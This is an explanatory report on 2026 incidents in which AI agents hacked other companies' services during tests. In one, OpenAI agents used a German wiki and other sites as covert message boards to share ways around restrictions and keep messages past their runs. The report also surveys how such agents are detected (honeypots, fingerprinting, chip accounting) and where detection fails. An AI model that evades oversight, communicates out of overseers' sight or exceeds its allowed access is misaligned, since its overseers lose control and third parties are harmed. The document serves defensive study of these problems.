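On August 6, the news site The Information reported Meta's case, and Meta confirmed it to Fortune (2026). Irregular had again given a model internet access by mistake, and the model had exploited a security flaw in another company's service. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), citing The Information, identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and adds that it altered the victim's internal environment. An Irregular spokesperson called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed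 a week earlier and said it was not a sandbox escape.

So one fault at one supplier explains Meta's incident and all four of Anthropic's. This weakens the case for treating the two companies' disclosures as independent evidence that escapes are common. It also gave other customers that used the same test environments an obvious place to look for similar incidents.

Meta has published much less than Anthropic or OpenAI. A letter released in August by a US senator's office asked the company for complete transcripts, the instructions it had given the model and the methods it had used to investigate (Office of Senator Blunt Rochester, 2026). In mid-August, SiliconANGLE reported that Meta was still investigating and planned to release more when it finished. Meta does not appear to have published a fuller account since, and it has not said publicly whether it searched its other evaluations.

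### Other reviews, and developers that have published none

METR runs many tests of its own on the leading models. On August 31, METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of these tests had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a more detailed account. The announcement includes neither the number of runs nor an estimate of what the scan might have missed, so it is only slightly reassuring.

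Before the July attack, METR had also listed 44 cases in its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and companies supplied two anonymously. In 25 cases the agent both exceeded its task and acted deceptively. None of the cases involved an agent effectively disabling a monitor or erasing the evidence, so METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught them all.

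That conclusion offers limited reassurance, because the collection includes only cases that someone caught and would miss an agent that successfully erased its tracks. METR warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. The list also depends heavily on which companies publish. Anthropic's documents supplied 21 of the 24 public cases, which probably reflects both how often its models fail and how much the company writes about those failures.

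The outside investigation of Anthropic's four incidents could eventually provide a stronger check than any of these. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on September 9. If the first eight weeks began then, they ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published any findings about the incidents. It has published two reviews of other Anthropic work, neither of which searched for further escapes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the company's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers had extensive access to private data, but they were studying how much AI was speeding up AI research.

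Of the four developers that METR studied in the spring, only Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have published results from searching their old runs. Meta has confirmed one incident, and no comparable review from Google is known. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, a month before the attack, Google DeepMind said a prototype monitor had analysed about a million coding-agent tasks and that most of the events it flagged did not stem from hostile intent.

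## What outside researchers found on the open web

Outsiders can't read a developer's transcripts, but they can search public websites for anything its agents left there. Four researchers began searching after the Hugging Face attack: Sydney Von Arx (who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale), Cormac Slade Byrd (a former quantitative trader), Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen. In late August 2026 they found thousands of messages from AI agents on DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. They published their report, *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, on September 4. OpenAI, which had known about the episode for weeks, confirmed it the next day.

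### How the researchers searched

The researchers began by guessing where agents would go. A developer may let an agent read the web during a task but forbid it to post anything. To leave a message anyway, the agent needs a website whose software, usually old, lets visitors make changes in a way the developer didn't think to block. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, quotes an appendix in which the researchers describe asking Kimi K3, an AI model, to list kinds of software with this weakness. Its answer included early wikis, and when they asked for examples, the second wiki program it listed was the one DseWiki appears to use.

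*OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a different version, in which the researchers asked OpenAI's model Sol where it would look for message boards if it went rogue. Both versions may be true, because the appendix mentions several methods.

A commenter on the report suggested that this worked because models learn from much the same text, so Kimi's list of likely sites probably resembled the agents' own. The method is therefore good at finding sites that almost any model would suggest, but much worse at finding one that an agent came across by luck.

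DseWiki stood out once someone looked at it. After about 20 edits in the previous decade, it received roughly 17,000 posts, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that the researchers noticed the superhuman speed of the activity and its intense focus on technical questions typical of AI tests. The users also called themselves and each other agents. A moderator had deleted many pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history. On a busy website that kept no history, the same messages might never have been found.

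### The dates and the counts

Agents made test edits on another wiki on May 11 and started posting on DseWiki on May 24. A moderator cleaned up on June 2. Activity rose sharply on June 16, and over the next week agents made about 13,000 edits, roughly three-quarters of the total. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) explains that the agents were doing timed web-research exercises. They used the wiki to share answers, ways around OpenAI's restrictions, and ways to keep their messages available after their runs ended. On June 19 some agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages and made backup copies. Posting stopped on June 22, apart from a brief burst on July 1 and 2.

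Published counts of the messages differ but are consistent. Seetharaman and Satter's figure of more than 15,000 edits is a minimum. SiliconANGLE's 17,000 covers DseWiki alone, while the figure of about 18,000 that Larsen announced appears to include other sites in the report. The posts on DseWiki carried 3,700 different self-chosen names, according to *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki*, an average of between four and five posts per name. The number of agents could be higher or lower, because one agent can use several names and several agents can pick the same one.

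### Whose agents they were

The posts were weak evidence of who ran the agents. About half the names suggested a link with OpenAI, but anyone could have typed them. Public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other companies. Visits to the wiki from OpenAI's own network were stronger evidence. Mowshowitz dates them to June 21 and 22, just before the posting stopped, which would be a strange coincidence if the agents belonged to someone else. OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

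Like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, these agents ran on their developer's machines. The researchers' best guess was that OpenAI had given the exercises to "agents within OpenAI". Neither the researchers nor the people who continued the search reported an escaped copy of a model. Some of the agents' traffic came through other cloud companies and Tor, but, as with the relays in the July attack, that doesn't mean a model was running there.

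The case weakens the argument that the July attack had rare causes, because looking up statistics has nothing to do with hacking. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, made this point to Seetharaman and Satter. He also thought that the agents' efforts to tamper with the wiki amounted to attempted hacking, which OpenAI disputed.

It is less clear how separate the two episodes were. OpenAI says the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Nolan reports that the researchers believe a different group of agents was involved, since the wiki agents had permission to use the web. But Mowshowitz thinks events on the wiki explain a prefix that agents later used on the message board inside OpenAI. If so, at least one habit carried over between the episodes, so they aren't fully independent evidence that escapes are common.

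### The hunt for further sites

Other people were finding more sites within hours of the report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the DseWiki data to his AI agent and told it to search elsewhere for the same odd names and phrases. He belongs to Swarmchasers, a volunteer group that works on a chat server. The group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026).

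In *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six investigators or groups. Many had looked for strings of data that appeared on both DseWiki and other sites at about the same time. Investigators also compared usernames, looked for work on the same obscure questions, such as cancer rates in Iowa, and in some cases traced visits to network addresses on Azure. These clues vary a lot in strength. A long, random-looking string is very unlikely to appear on two sites by chance. But a student might well look up cancer rates in Iowa, and an Azure address shows only that the traffic came from a Microsoft data centre.

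Most of the sites were obscure. Agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high-school teacher had built, and exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question on simple text-sharing sites. Vanderbilt University in Tennessee had a public statistics page for its web links. Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer, found that agents had requested one link tens of thousands of times, which recorded their queries in a log that anyone could read. The queries were for an FBI database of public crime statistics, which agents had reached with access keys that people had left exposed online. DeGraff could see this only because the university published the log, which few websites do.

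The investigators agreed that there were more than 10 further sites but gave different totals. DeGraff had found at least 10, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18, and Von Arx's group had 23 finds it considered credible. They may have counted sites differently. Helmut Leitner, a retired developer in Austria, hosts six of the affected wikis, which one investigator might count as six sites and another as one.

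Nobody has confirmed who ran the agents at most of these places. Satter and Seetharaman could not verify each claim, and Axios reports that most of the Swarmchasers' finds are a handful of posts that the volunteers can read but not trace to a company. OpenAI did not directly answer when the reporters asked how many sites its agents had used. Its September 5 statement referred to wiki sites in the plural, but Axios wrote five days later that the company had acknowledged only the German one. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the outsiders' lists with the organisations that OpenAI has notified, which would show how much the outsiders had missed.

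The investigators mostly took clues from DseWiki and looked for the same agents elsewhere, so the 23 further sites, even if all are genuine, are more evidence of one episode rather than 23 further escapes. The investigators learned that this episode was larger than the first report had found, and that it started earlier and ended later.

### Estimating how many sites nobody found

Two incomplete lists can give a rough idea of how many sites are missing from both. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see what share of a second catch is marked.

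Suppose that 12 sites appear on both Yoon's list of 18 and Von Arx's list of 23. (The 12 is an assumption, made only to show the method.) Von Arx's group would then have found 12 of Yoon's 18 sites, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the sites, its 23 finds imply a total of about 35. The general formula is:

estimated total = (sites on first list × sites on second list) / sites on both lists.

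The two lists would contain 29 different sites between them, leaving about six that neither group had found. That estimate changes a lot depending on how many sites appear on both lists.

| Sites on both lists (assumed) | Different sites found | Estimated total | Estimated sites still unfound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33 | 52 | 19 |
| 12 | 29 | 35 | 6 |
| 16 | 25 | 26 | 1 |

Chance also affects the estimate when the lists are this short. With an overlap of 12, the true total could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to about 41, even if the method's assumptions hold.

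The formula assumes that a site on one list is no more likely than any other site to be on the second, which probably isn't true here. The groups used many of the same clues from DseWiki, and some investigators posted their finds on social media, where others could see them. Both make the overlap larger than it would be for independent searches, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose there were another 35 sites where agents had left no strings, names or topics that also appeared on DseWiki. Neither group would have found them, so the lists would be the same, and the estimate would still be 35 when the true total was 70.

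False finds raise the estimate instead. Suppose three of Yoon's sites and five of Von Arx's were human spam, and each of the eight was on only one list. Without them, the lists would have 15 and 18 sites, still with 12 in common, and the estimate would fall from 35 to about 23.

Shared clues are probably the bigger problem, because checking can't add a site that nobody knew how to look for. The estimate also covers only sites like those already on the lists. Von Arx did not offer a total, telling Satter and Seetharaman, "We have no idea how much is out there."

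### Searches by a forensics firm and a website owner

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics start-up, looked for sites that agents had taken data from, including sites where the agents had posted nothing. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the firm studied public records from March to September 20 and counted 55 sites, including the FBI's crime statistics and the Mayo Clinic. This figure can't be compared with Von Arx's 23, because agents are often supposed to read public websites. Most of the data was public, and OpenAI said much of the activity was routine research. But the firm also reported that agents had created accounts, looked for exposed configuration files and sent requests through other companies' services. No outside expert had confirmed the firm's findings when Smalley wrote.

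Asymmetric said public information alone could not show whether the agents had reached sensitive data, and that the agents had used methods that erased records of their activity. In one case, agents got non-public data from Australia's Medicare system, but no open-web search revealed this. OpenAI learned of it in mid-August, and Australia's prime minister later made it public. OpenAI's own records should show much more than the traces its agents left on websites, but they are expensive to review. OpenAI says it is reviewing 50 petabytes of them at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

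Website owners also have records that outsiders can't see. After the reports about rogue agents, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, investigated its own sites and published the results on October 5. It found edits that it believed OpenAI's agents had made. Almost all were tests in practice areas that general readers don't see, but a few changed the settings of a citation tool, apparently to make it fetch data from other websites. Agents also tried and failed to break into a note-taking tool, and made millions of requests that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation found no evidence that agents had used its sites to coordinate or had stolen information (Greig, 2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*).

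This is better evidence than an outsider could get from the public pages, because the heavy traffic and failed break-ins would show up mainly in server logs. But the foundation focused on agents run by OpenAI, so it could have missed other developers' agents. The foundation has a security team and still complained about the effort it took to investigate the activity and identify who was behind it, so the owner of a small hobby wiki is unlikely to do as much.

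### Why a public search could miss a running system

These searches found past activity whose traces were still readable. Agents had stopped posting on DseWiki nearly two months before the researchers came across it. A dated post shows that an agent was active on that day, but not whether it is still running.

The agents on DseWiki wrote in public because they had limited time and OpenAI had not given them a way to talk to each other. A model running on a stolen or rented machine could keep notes on its own disk, and its copies could exchange messages through private channels, so it might never post on a public website. These searches were therefore unlikely to find the kind of uncontrolled system that most worries people, which is copied weights running on someone else's computers.

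A reader of the researchers' report asked in the comments whether someone should also look for copied weights, since the researchers seemed to have looked only for messages. Their method may have been quite good at finding message boards on old wikis, but it had almost no chance of detecting a copy that posted no messages, so finding none barely changes the chance that one exists.

Traces also disappear as moderators clean up their sites. Another reader proposed sweeping the web regularly to save the evidence and catch new cases as they happen. Future searchers will have to watch for imitations, because anyone can now copy the names and phrases in the published data. A find is more convincing if the website's own records date it to before September 4.

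### Public lists of AI incidents

Several organisations collect reports of AI incidents in public databases, but the number of entries is a poor guide to the number of incidents. By September 6, the OECD's machine-written incident monitor had at least three entries on the single DseWiki incident. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the events to spring 2024, and *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) has them starting in May 2023. Both entries place the incident in an earlier year than it happened. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combines it with the attack on Hugging Face.

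The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1668* is worded more cautiously. It describes the agents as "apparently linked to OpenAI", notes that OpenAI disputed calling the activity hacking, and directs readers to the researchers' evidence. But like METR's list of incidents, these databases include only cases that someone has noticed. The DseWiki case was added only after Von Arx and her colleagues had published, more than three months after the first posts appeared there.

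## Searching networks, cloud accounts and hosted models

Volunteers searching the open web could read only what agents had left in public. Companies that rent out computers or sell access to AI models have better records, which show who opened an account, which API key was used to call a model and where the traffic went. There are far too many of these records to read them all, so investigators usually start with traces from a known incident and look for the same traces elsewhere.

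### How two investigations turned out to be one

Hugging Face uses a language model to separate real threats from the daily noise in its security records, and says that a connection between several scattered warnings revealed the break-in. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a staff member within minutes on any day of the week. The intruder had moved through its systems over a weekend, so the old alerts were presumably slower.

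Staff then had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Forlini reports that most of these failed, so anyone reading the log from the top would have spent most of their time on dead ends. Hugging Face used AI agents running on GLM-5.2 to analyze it. The agents took hours instead of days to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. They also extracted indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses, account names, keys and files that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere. Hugging Face replaced the affected credentials, rebuilt the machines and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

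Hugging Face still didn't know whose agents had breached its systems. Comparing accounts with OpenAI might not have helped, because the two companies at first described the break-in differently. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI described stolen credentials and an unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset.

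Matching traces found by both companies linked OpenAI's agents to the attack on Hugging Face. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files from the outside storage account its agents had used, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. OpenAI learned of its own role when it was told that the credentials had already been revoked because of the attack. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store.

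OpenAI took the matching keys as evidence only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. Two investigations are very unlikely to find the same long random key by chance, but the agents had found some of their keys in public, where another intruder could have found them too. The shared storage account and the network name made a coincidence much harder to believe.

Hugging Face's post of July 16 did not list any of these traces. If the post had included the name of the package store, OpenAI might have recognised its own machine four days earlier, though it isn't clear whether Hugging Face had found the name by then. Companies often have good reason to share such lists privately, because an intruder can learn what the defenders know from a published one.

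### Looking for the same traces elsewhere

Investigators can send their list of known traces to cloud companies, model providers and national cyber agencies, which then search their own records for matches. Some of this matching already happens automatically. The US cyber agency, CISA, runs a service that looks up domain names for federal agencies. It can block or redirect a request that matches a known trace, and it alerts the agency whose computer sent the request.

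Some matches are much stronger evidence than others. A matching file hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, is strong evidence that two machines hold an identical file. A matching network address is weaker evidence because cloud companies reassign addresses between customers, so investigators have to check who was using the address at the time.

Even a correct match may lead to a victim. An investigator who traced the July agents' traffic to Modal would have reached a company whose platform nobody had broken into, and then a customer whose only mistake was not requiring a login.

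Once a provider finds a match, it can copy the records, revoke the keys and suspend the accounts. If something keeps trying to use a revoked key, investigators can tell from the failed attempts that a program is still running and where its traffic comes from.

A system that rents its own chips also has to pay for them, so investigators can look for other accounts paid for with the same card or digital wallet. How much the provider knows about the payer depends on customer-identity rules. Payment records would have helped investigators little in the July case, because the agents used other people's accounts and machines, and any bills went to the owners.

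The main weakness of this kind of search is that it finds only systems connected to an incident someone has already noticed. A system with its own keys and accounts would match nothing on the list.

### Why the location of the model matters

A harness that calls a commercial model is the easiest kind of loose system for the model's provider to find, because each call gives the provider a key, an account, an address and the text. The provider can search that text for known phrases, such as the prefix that the July agents put on their messages. But many customers legitimately leave agents running overnight, and a forgotten or stolen harness may look much like theirs.

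If a copy of a model runs on rented chips, the cloud company knows who opened the account, how many chips it uses and how much data goes in and out. It usually doesn't know what the customer's programs are doing, so sixteen chips running around the clock could be an escaped model or an ordinary business.

A copy on private hardware is hardest to find because no provider can monitor how it is used. Outsiders might see only some internet traffic and a higher electricity bill. *Silent Brothers*, a study by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, similarly contrasts hosted models, whose providers can watch for abuse, with downloaded weights, which people can build into systems the developer will never see.

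### Decoy servers

A decoy server, or honeypot, is set up to look like a poorly protected computer and records every attempt to break in. It has no legitimate users, so its owner can treat every visitor as suspicious. But nearly all the visitors are simple automated programs, and it is hard to pick out the AI agents among them.

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a Palisade Research project, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to detect AI agents by planting instructions in the text that a visitor sees after connecting to a decoy server. The instructions included questions that a simple program couldn't understand. An AI agent might well obey them, but so might a curious person, so they also timed the replies. The agents they had tested in advance typically answered within 1.7 seconds, faster than a person can read and type.

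In about three months, Reworr and Volkov's decoys recorded 8,130,731 attempts and flagged eight as possible AI agents, or about one in a million. One of the eight followed the planted instructions but often took more than 10 seconds between commands, so Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person. A false-positive rate of one in a million would be enough to explain all eight.

The project's public dashboard, Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot*, had recorded 16,629,593 attempts by December 2025. It listed 14 possible agents, three of which had passed both the instruction test and the timing test. All 14 detections came from seven network addresses, so there may have been fewer than 14 separate agents.

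The first trial used only 10 addresses, so these figures don't show that AI intruders were rare. In one incident, Anthropic's research model scanned about 9,000 targets. If it had chosen them at random from the roughly 4.3 billion addresses in the internet's older numbering system, it would have had about a 1 in 48,000 chance of reaching one of the 10 decoys. Reworr and Volkov improved the odds by giving the decoys tempting names and getting them listed in search engines that hackers use. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face chose it because they thought it held material for their test, so they would have had little reason to visit an unrelated server.

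A detection also doesn't show that the agent was out of control. A criminal may have sent it.

Fake keys might work better for detecting agents like the July ones. *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, by Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky, describes planted credentials designed specifically to attract AI attackers. The July agents collected keys that people had left exposed and tried them, so a fake key in the right dataset could have raised an alarm as soon as they used it. Ordinary criminals also collect exposed keys, so the fake key's owner would still have to work out which kind of intruder had taken it.

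Other decoys pose as unprotected model servers, which might attract a harness that has lost access to its model. *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes an earlier project of this kind, HIVE-AI, which received 16,682 attack requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days. Most of the attackers may have been people or simple programs looking for free computing.

Newer decoys try to identify the model behind an attack. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built services that hold something an intruder wants, such as access keys, and require written information before releasing it. The researchers identify the model from what the agent states about itself and from its writing style, which they compare with samples from known models. In laboratory attacks by 15 models, this method identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on two of the decoys. Most of that success came from agents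 giving their model's name, although about a third of runs also included a false one. Writing style alone identified the right model in roughly half of the runs when the test conditions resembled the training data, compared with 7% for a blind guess.

Pasquini and colleagues also identified the harness from small differences in how these programs carry out commands. They were right in 92% of runs, but had only four harnesses to choose from. The clearest evidence decided 44% of the runs and was always correct, while weaker evidence decided most of the others. An investigator should therefore ask how strong the evidence is for a particular identification.

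The comparison of writing styles picks the closest model in its collection, so it would misidentify an unreleased model unless the developer had supplied samples. Hugging Face's intruder ran mostly on an unreleased model. The testers sent their agents straight to the decoys, so the 90% is the chance of identifying an agent that has already reached a decoy. The test did not measure how many agents would reach one on their own.

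### Scanning the internet for model servers

Investigators can also scan the internet by contacting machines and seeing which ones respond. SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that maps devices on the internet, looked for computers running Ollama, a free program for running open-weight models. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but the computer's owner can change a setting so that it accepts them from anyone.

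The scans found 175,108 such machines in 130 countries over 293 days. Just over 30% were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026). NewMaxx (2026) cites a later estimate of about 300,000 by the security company Cyera, though the two figures may come from different methods.

The 175,108 machines were not all online at once. 36% of them appeared in the scans only once, while about 23,000 accounted for most of the observations. Nearly half of all the machines advertised models that could use tools, an ability an agent needs, and at least 201 ran with standard instructions to ignore safety limits.

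Almost all of these machines are probably untracked but still under someone's control, and a scan can't reliably distinguish them from uncontrolled ones. SentinelLABS couldn't establish even the type of network for 16% to 19% of the machines, depending on the method. If one of those looked suspicious, investigators might not know whom to call.

The scan also misses any model that its owner hasn't opened to the internet. The most common models it found had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model, so the scan is better evidence about hobbyists and small businesses than about stolen weights.

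### Identifying a model from its answers

A developer worried about theft could send prompts to suspicious servers and compare the answers with those of its own model. This is possible because a model asked repeatedly for a one-word answer favours some words over others, and the pattern differs between models.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) measured these patterns in 165 models. With the full set of questions, its test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning it could be set to accept 7.3% of wrong models and reject 7.3% of right ones. With about 100 short questions, the rate was still below 11%. That is good enough to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises. The test could not distinguish one supposedly proprietary flagship model from an open-weight Qwen model.

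If one of the 175,108 Ollama machines held a stolen model, testing them all at the same error rate would probably flag the right machine, along with about 12,800 others. Using three independent tests with that error rate, and requiring a match on all three, would reduce the false matches to about 68 but miss the stolen model about 20% of the time. Further tests based on the same habits would not be independent, so the real result would be worse.

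A retrained model is even harder to recognise. *One Token Is Enough* assigned models to the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) concludes that tracing a model's ancestry from its answers alone "remains challenging". Early results can also be misleading. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) examined a test based on how many tokens a service counts in each question. The test worked perfectly on the data used to develop it. On new data, it gave a result in only half of the cases and recognised only half of the related models among those, so it would have recognised roughly a quarter of them overall.

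Even a correct match does not prove that a model has escaped. If the model is open-weight, anyone may be running it. If it is a commercial model, the suspicious server may be forwarding questions to the provider rather than holding the weights itself. The provider can test this by asking the server something unusual and checking whether the question arrives at its own machines. A match with a model the developer has never released would be much more alarming, because few people should have access to it.

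None of these tests works on a server that rejects requests from unknown users. If investigators can get hold of the machine, they can compare the weights directly, which is far more reliable.

### What the Conficker worm's defenders could count

Defenders have tracked a self-spreading program across millions of computers before. Conficker, a worm that appeared in November 2008, infected Windows machines in more than 190 countries. Infected machines regularly contacted a list of domain names to look for instructions. In early versions, a formula produced 250 names a day, according to the Conficker Working Group (2010), a coalition of companies and researchers that fought the worm.

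The defenders worked out the formula, so they knew in advance which names the worm would try. They could then register those names themselves and direct the traffic to their own servers, a technique called sinkholing. Infected machines then reported to the defenders, who could count them and see which networks they were on. This took a great deal of cooperation. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), written for the body that coordinates internet names, describes a containment effort that lasted nearly a year.

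Counting the machines turned out to be much easier than cleaning them. More than five million were still infected around 2010, and the working group considered this its biggest failure. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, used the sinkhole's records to study national clean-up campaigns. Six years after the defenders took over the traffic, nearly a million machines remained infected, although the attackers had long since abandoned the worm. Taken together, these figures suggest that the number halved only about every two years. (Both are approximate, because several machines can share one address and one machine can use several.)

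Conficker's copies couldn't plan their own actions, so they had to make contact to get instructions. An AI agent can plan its own next step, so it doesn't need orders from an operator. If its harness calls a hosted model, those calls are a regular signal that the provider can use much like a sinkhole. But if the model runs on the same machine as the harness, there may be no regular signal to redirect, and defenders would lose the main advantage they had against Conficker.

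### What governments could do if a search failed

It is unclear whether any government has published a procedure for finding an AI system whose location nobody knows. Ordinary cyber incident response covers the early steps, such as sharing traces and revoking keys, but it generally depends on someone having noticed an intrusion.

*Infinite Potential*, from the research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to find out who was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

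The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines a more extreme case, in which a rogue AI is spreading around the world and threatens catastrophe. It considers three measures the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and the damage to power grids could hurt people more than the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

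Another option is to shut down the internet. The United States has some leverage, since nine of the 12 organisations that run the top level of the internet's naming system have their headquarters there. If all 12 stopped running it, most lookups would probably fail after about a day. But Vermeer doubts that a capable AI would depend on a system designed for human convenience. Physically cutting the connections would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and some 600 undersea cables, and networks would still route traffic around the cuts. A shutdown would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet to coordinate.

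The third option is to release specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue system for computing power or find and delete it. Nobody has shown that such tools would work, and they could get out of control themselves.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three is likely to be reliable. He recommends that governments plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. The measures are so destructive partly because the first two would hit everyone's computers to reach the few that matter. Where authorities can identify specific targets, Vermeer favours narrower steps such as cutting power to a group of data centres, but someone has to find the right data centres first.

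## Accounting for chips, data centres and copies of models

Authorities could look for hidden AI systems, even without a clue from an earlier incident, by recording which AI chips exist, who holds them and what they are running, and then investigating anything the records don't explain. Nuclear inspectors have worked this way for decades. Their methods suit chips fairly well but don't work for copies of a model.

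### How inspectors account for nuclear material

The operator of a nuclear plant keeps a running account of the material in each part of the site, and from time to time its staff measure what is really there. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for*, a glossary entry, gives the formula for the gap between the two figures:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". PB is the amount at the start of the period, X is what came in, Y is what went out, and PE is the amount that staff measure at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 120 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 490. Going by its records, it should have 130 left. If staff measure 127, the MUF is 3 kilograms.

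Whether that is alarming depends on the form of the material. If the plant only stores sealed items, such as fuel rods, staff can count them, and the gap should be zero. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, treats any gap at such a plant as a serious problem, because either an item is missing or the records are wrong. At a plant that dissolves and processes plutonium, the records never exactly match the measured amount, because every measurement is slightly off and some material sticks in the pipes.

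If these errors have a standard deviation of 2 kilograms, a gap of 3 kilograms or more would appear about 7% of the time with nothing missing. Inspectors who accept a false alarm in one period out of 20 would set their alarm at about 3.3 kilograms. They would catch a theft of 8 kilograms, which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) treats as roughly enough for a bomb, about 99% of the time, but a theft of 3 kilograms only about 44% of the time.

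The error also grows with the amount of material. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year with an error of 1% would have an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors therefore combine the arithmetic with containment and surveillance (seals on the containers and cameras in the rooms), as Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* describes.

### Why a count of copies can't reveal a theft

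Suppose a developer keeps three copies of a model's weights and an intruder copies one of them. Staff count again and still find three, so the formula gives (3 + 0 − 0) − 3 = 0 and the theft goes undetected. The formula can reveal a theft of plutonium because less plutonium is left to count, but copying a file leaves the original in place, and the new copy is somewhere the staff don't count.

For model weights, the counterparts of seals and cameras are encryption and access logs. A developer has to rely on these much more heavily than a nuclear plant relies on its seals and cameras.

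Chips can be counted like sealed fuel rods, because each is a physical object that can be in only one place. Suppose an exporter has recorded 10,000 chips at a site abroad, delivers 5,000 more and takes back 200 broken ones. Auditors should find 14,800. If they find 14,500, 300 are missing, enough to run 18 copies of the trillion-parameter model from the earlier examples at 16 chips each.

Auditors can save work by checking a random sample of the serial numbers on record. If 300 of 14,800 chips are missing, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them. If only 16 are missing, the chance falls to about 10%.

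A bigger gap in the analogy is that a thief has to take plutonium away, whereas an agent that breaks into a server can use its chips where they are. Auditors would still find every chip in its rack, and their count would be correct. Accounting for chips can find uncontrolled systems of this kind only if it also covers what the chips are doing, which is by far the hardest part.

### Checking where chips are

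A full registry would list every chip's serial number, owner and approved location, and record each sale, move and breakdown. The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would introduce some of this tracking. Within a year of becoming law, it would have the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to carry a mechanism that shows whether anyone has diverted them to a forbidden country.

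The bill leaves the choice of mechanism open. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) listed on-site audits, certificates from an American company that controls the chips, and "ping-based" location checks. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that the version a House committee passed in March 2026 calls for "periodic" audits instead of random ones. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move chips beforehand. The objection is sound, but Commerce could meet it by sending auditors at short notice, because periodic audits don't have to be announced far in advance.

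A ping-based location check relies on the speed of light. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, the chip answers using a key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 100 kilometres away for each millisecond of the round trip. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets its answer within 5 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 500 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least 25 milliseconds. Its holder could make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but couldn't make it seem nearer.

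Such a check provides no information about a chip that doesn't respond. The chip may have broken, its owner may have unplugged it, or it may be in another country. But an inspector could use the registry to find out which chip to ask about and whom to ask.

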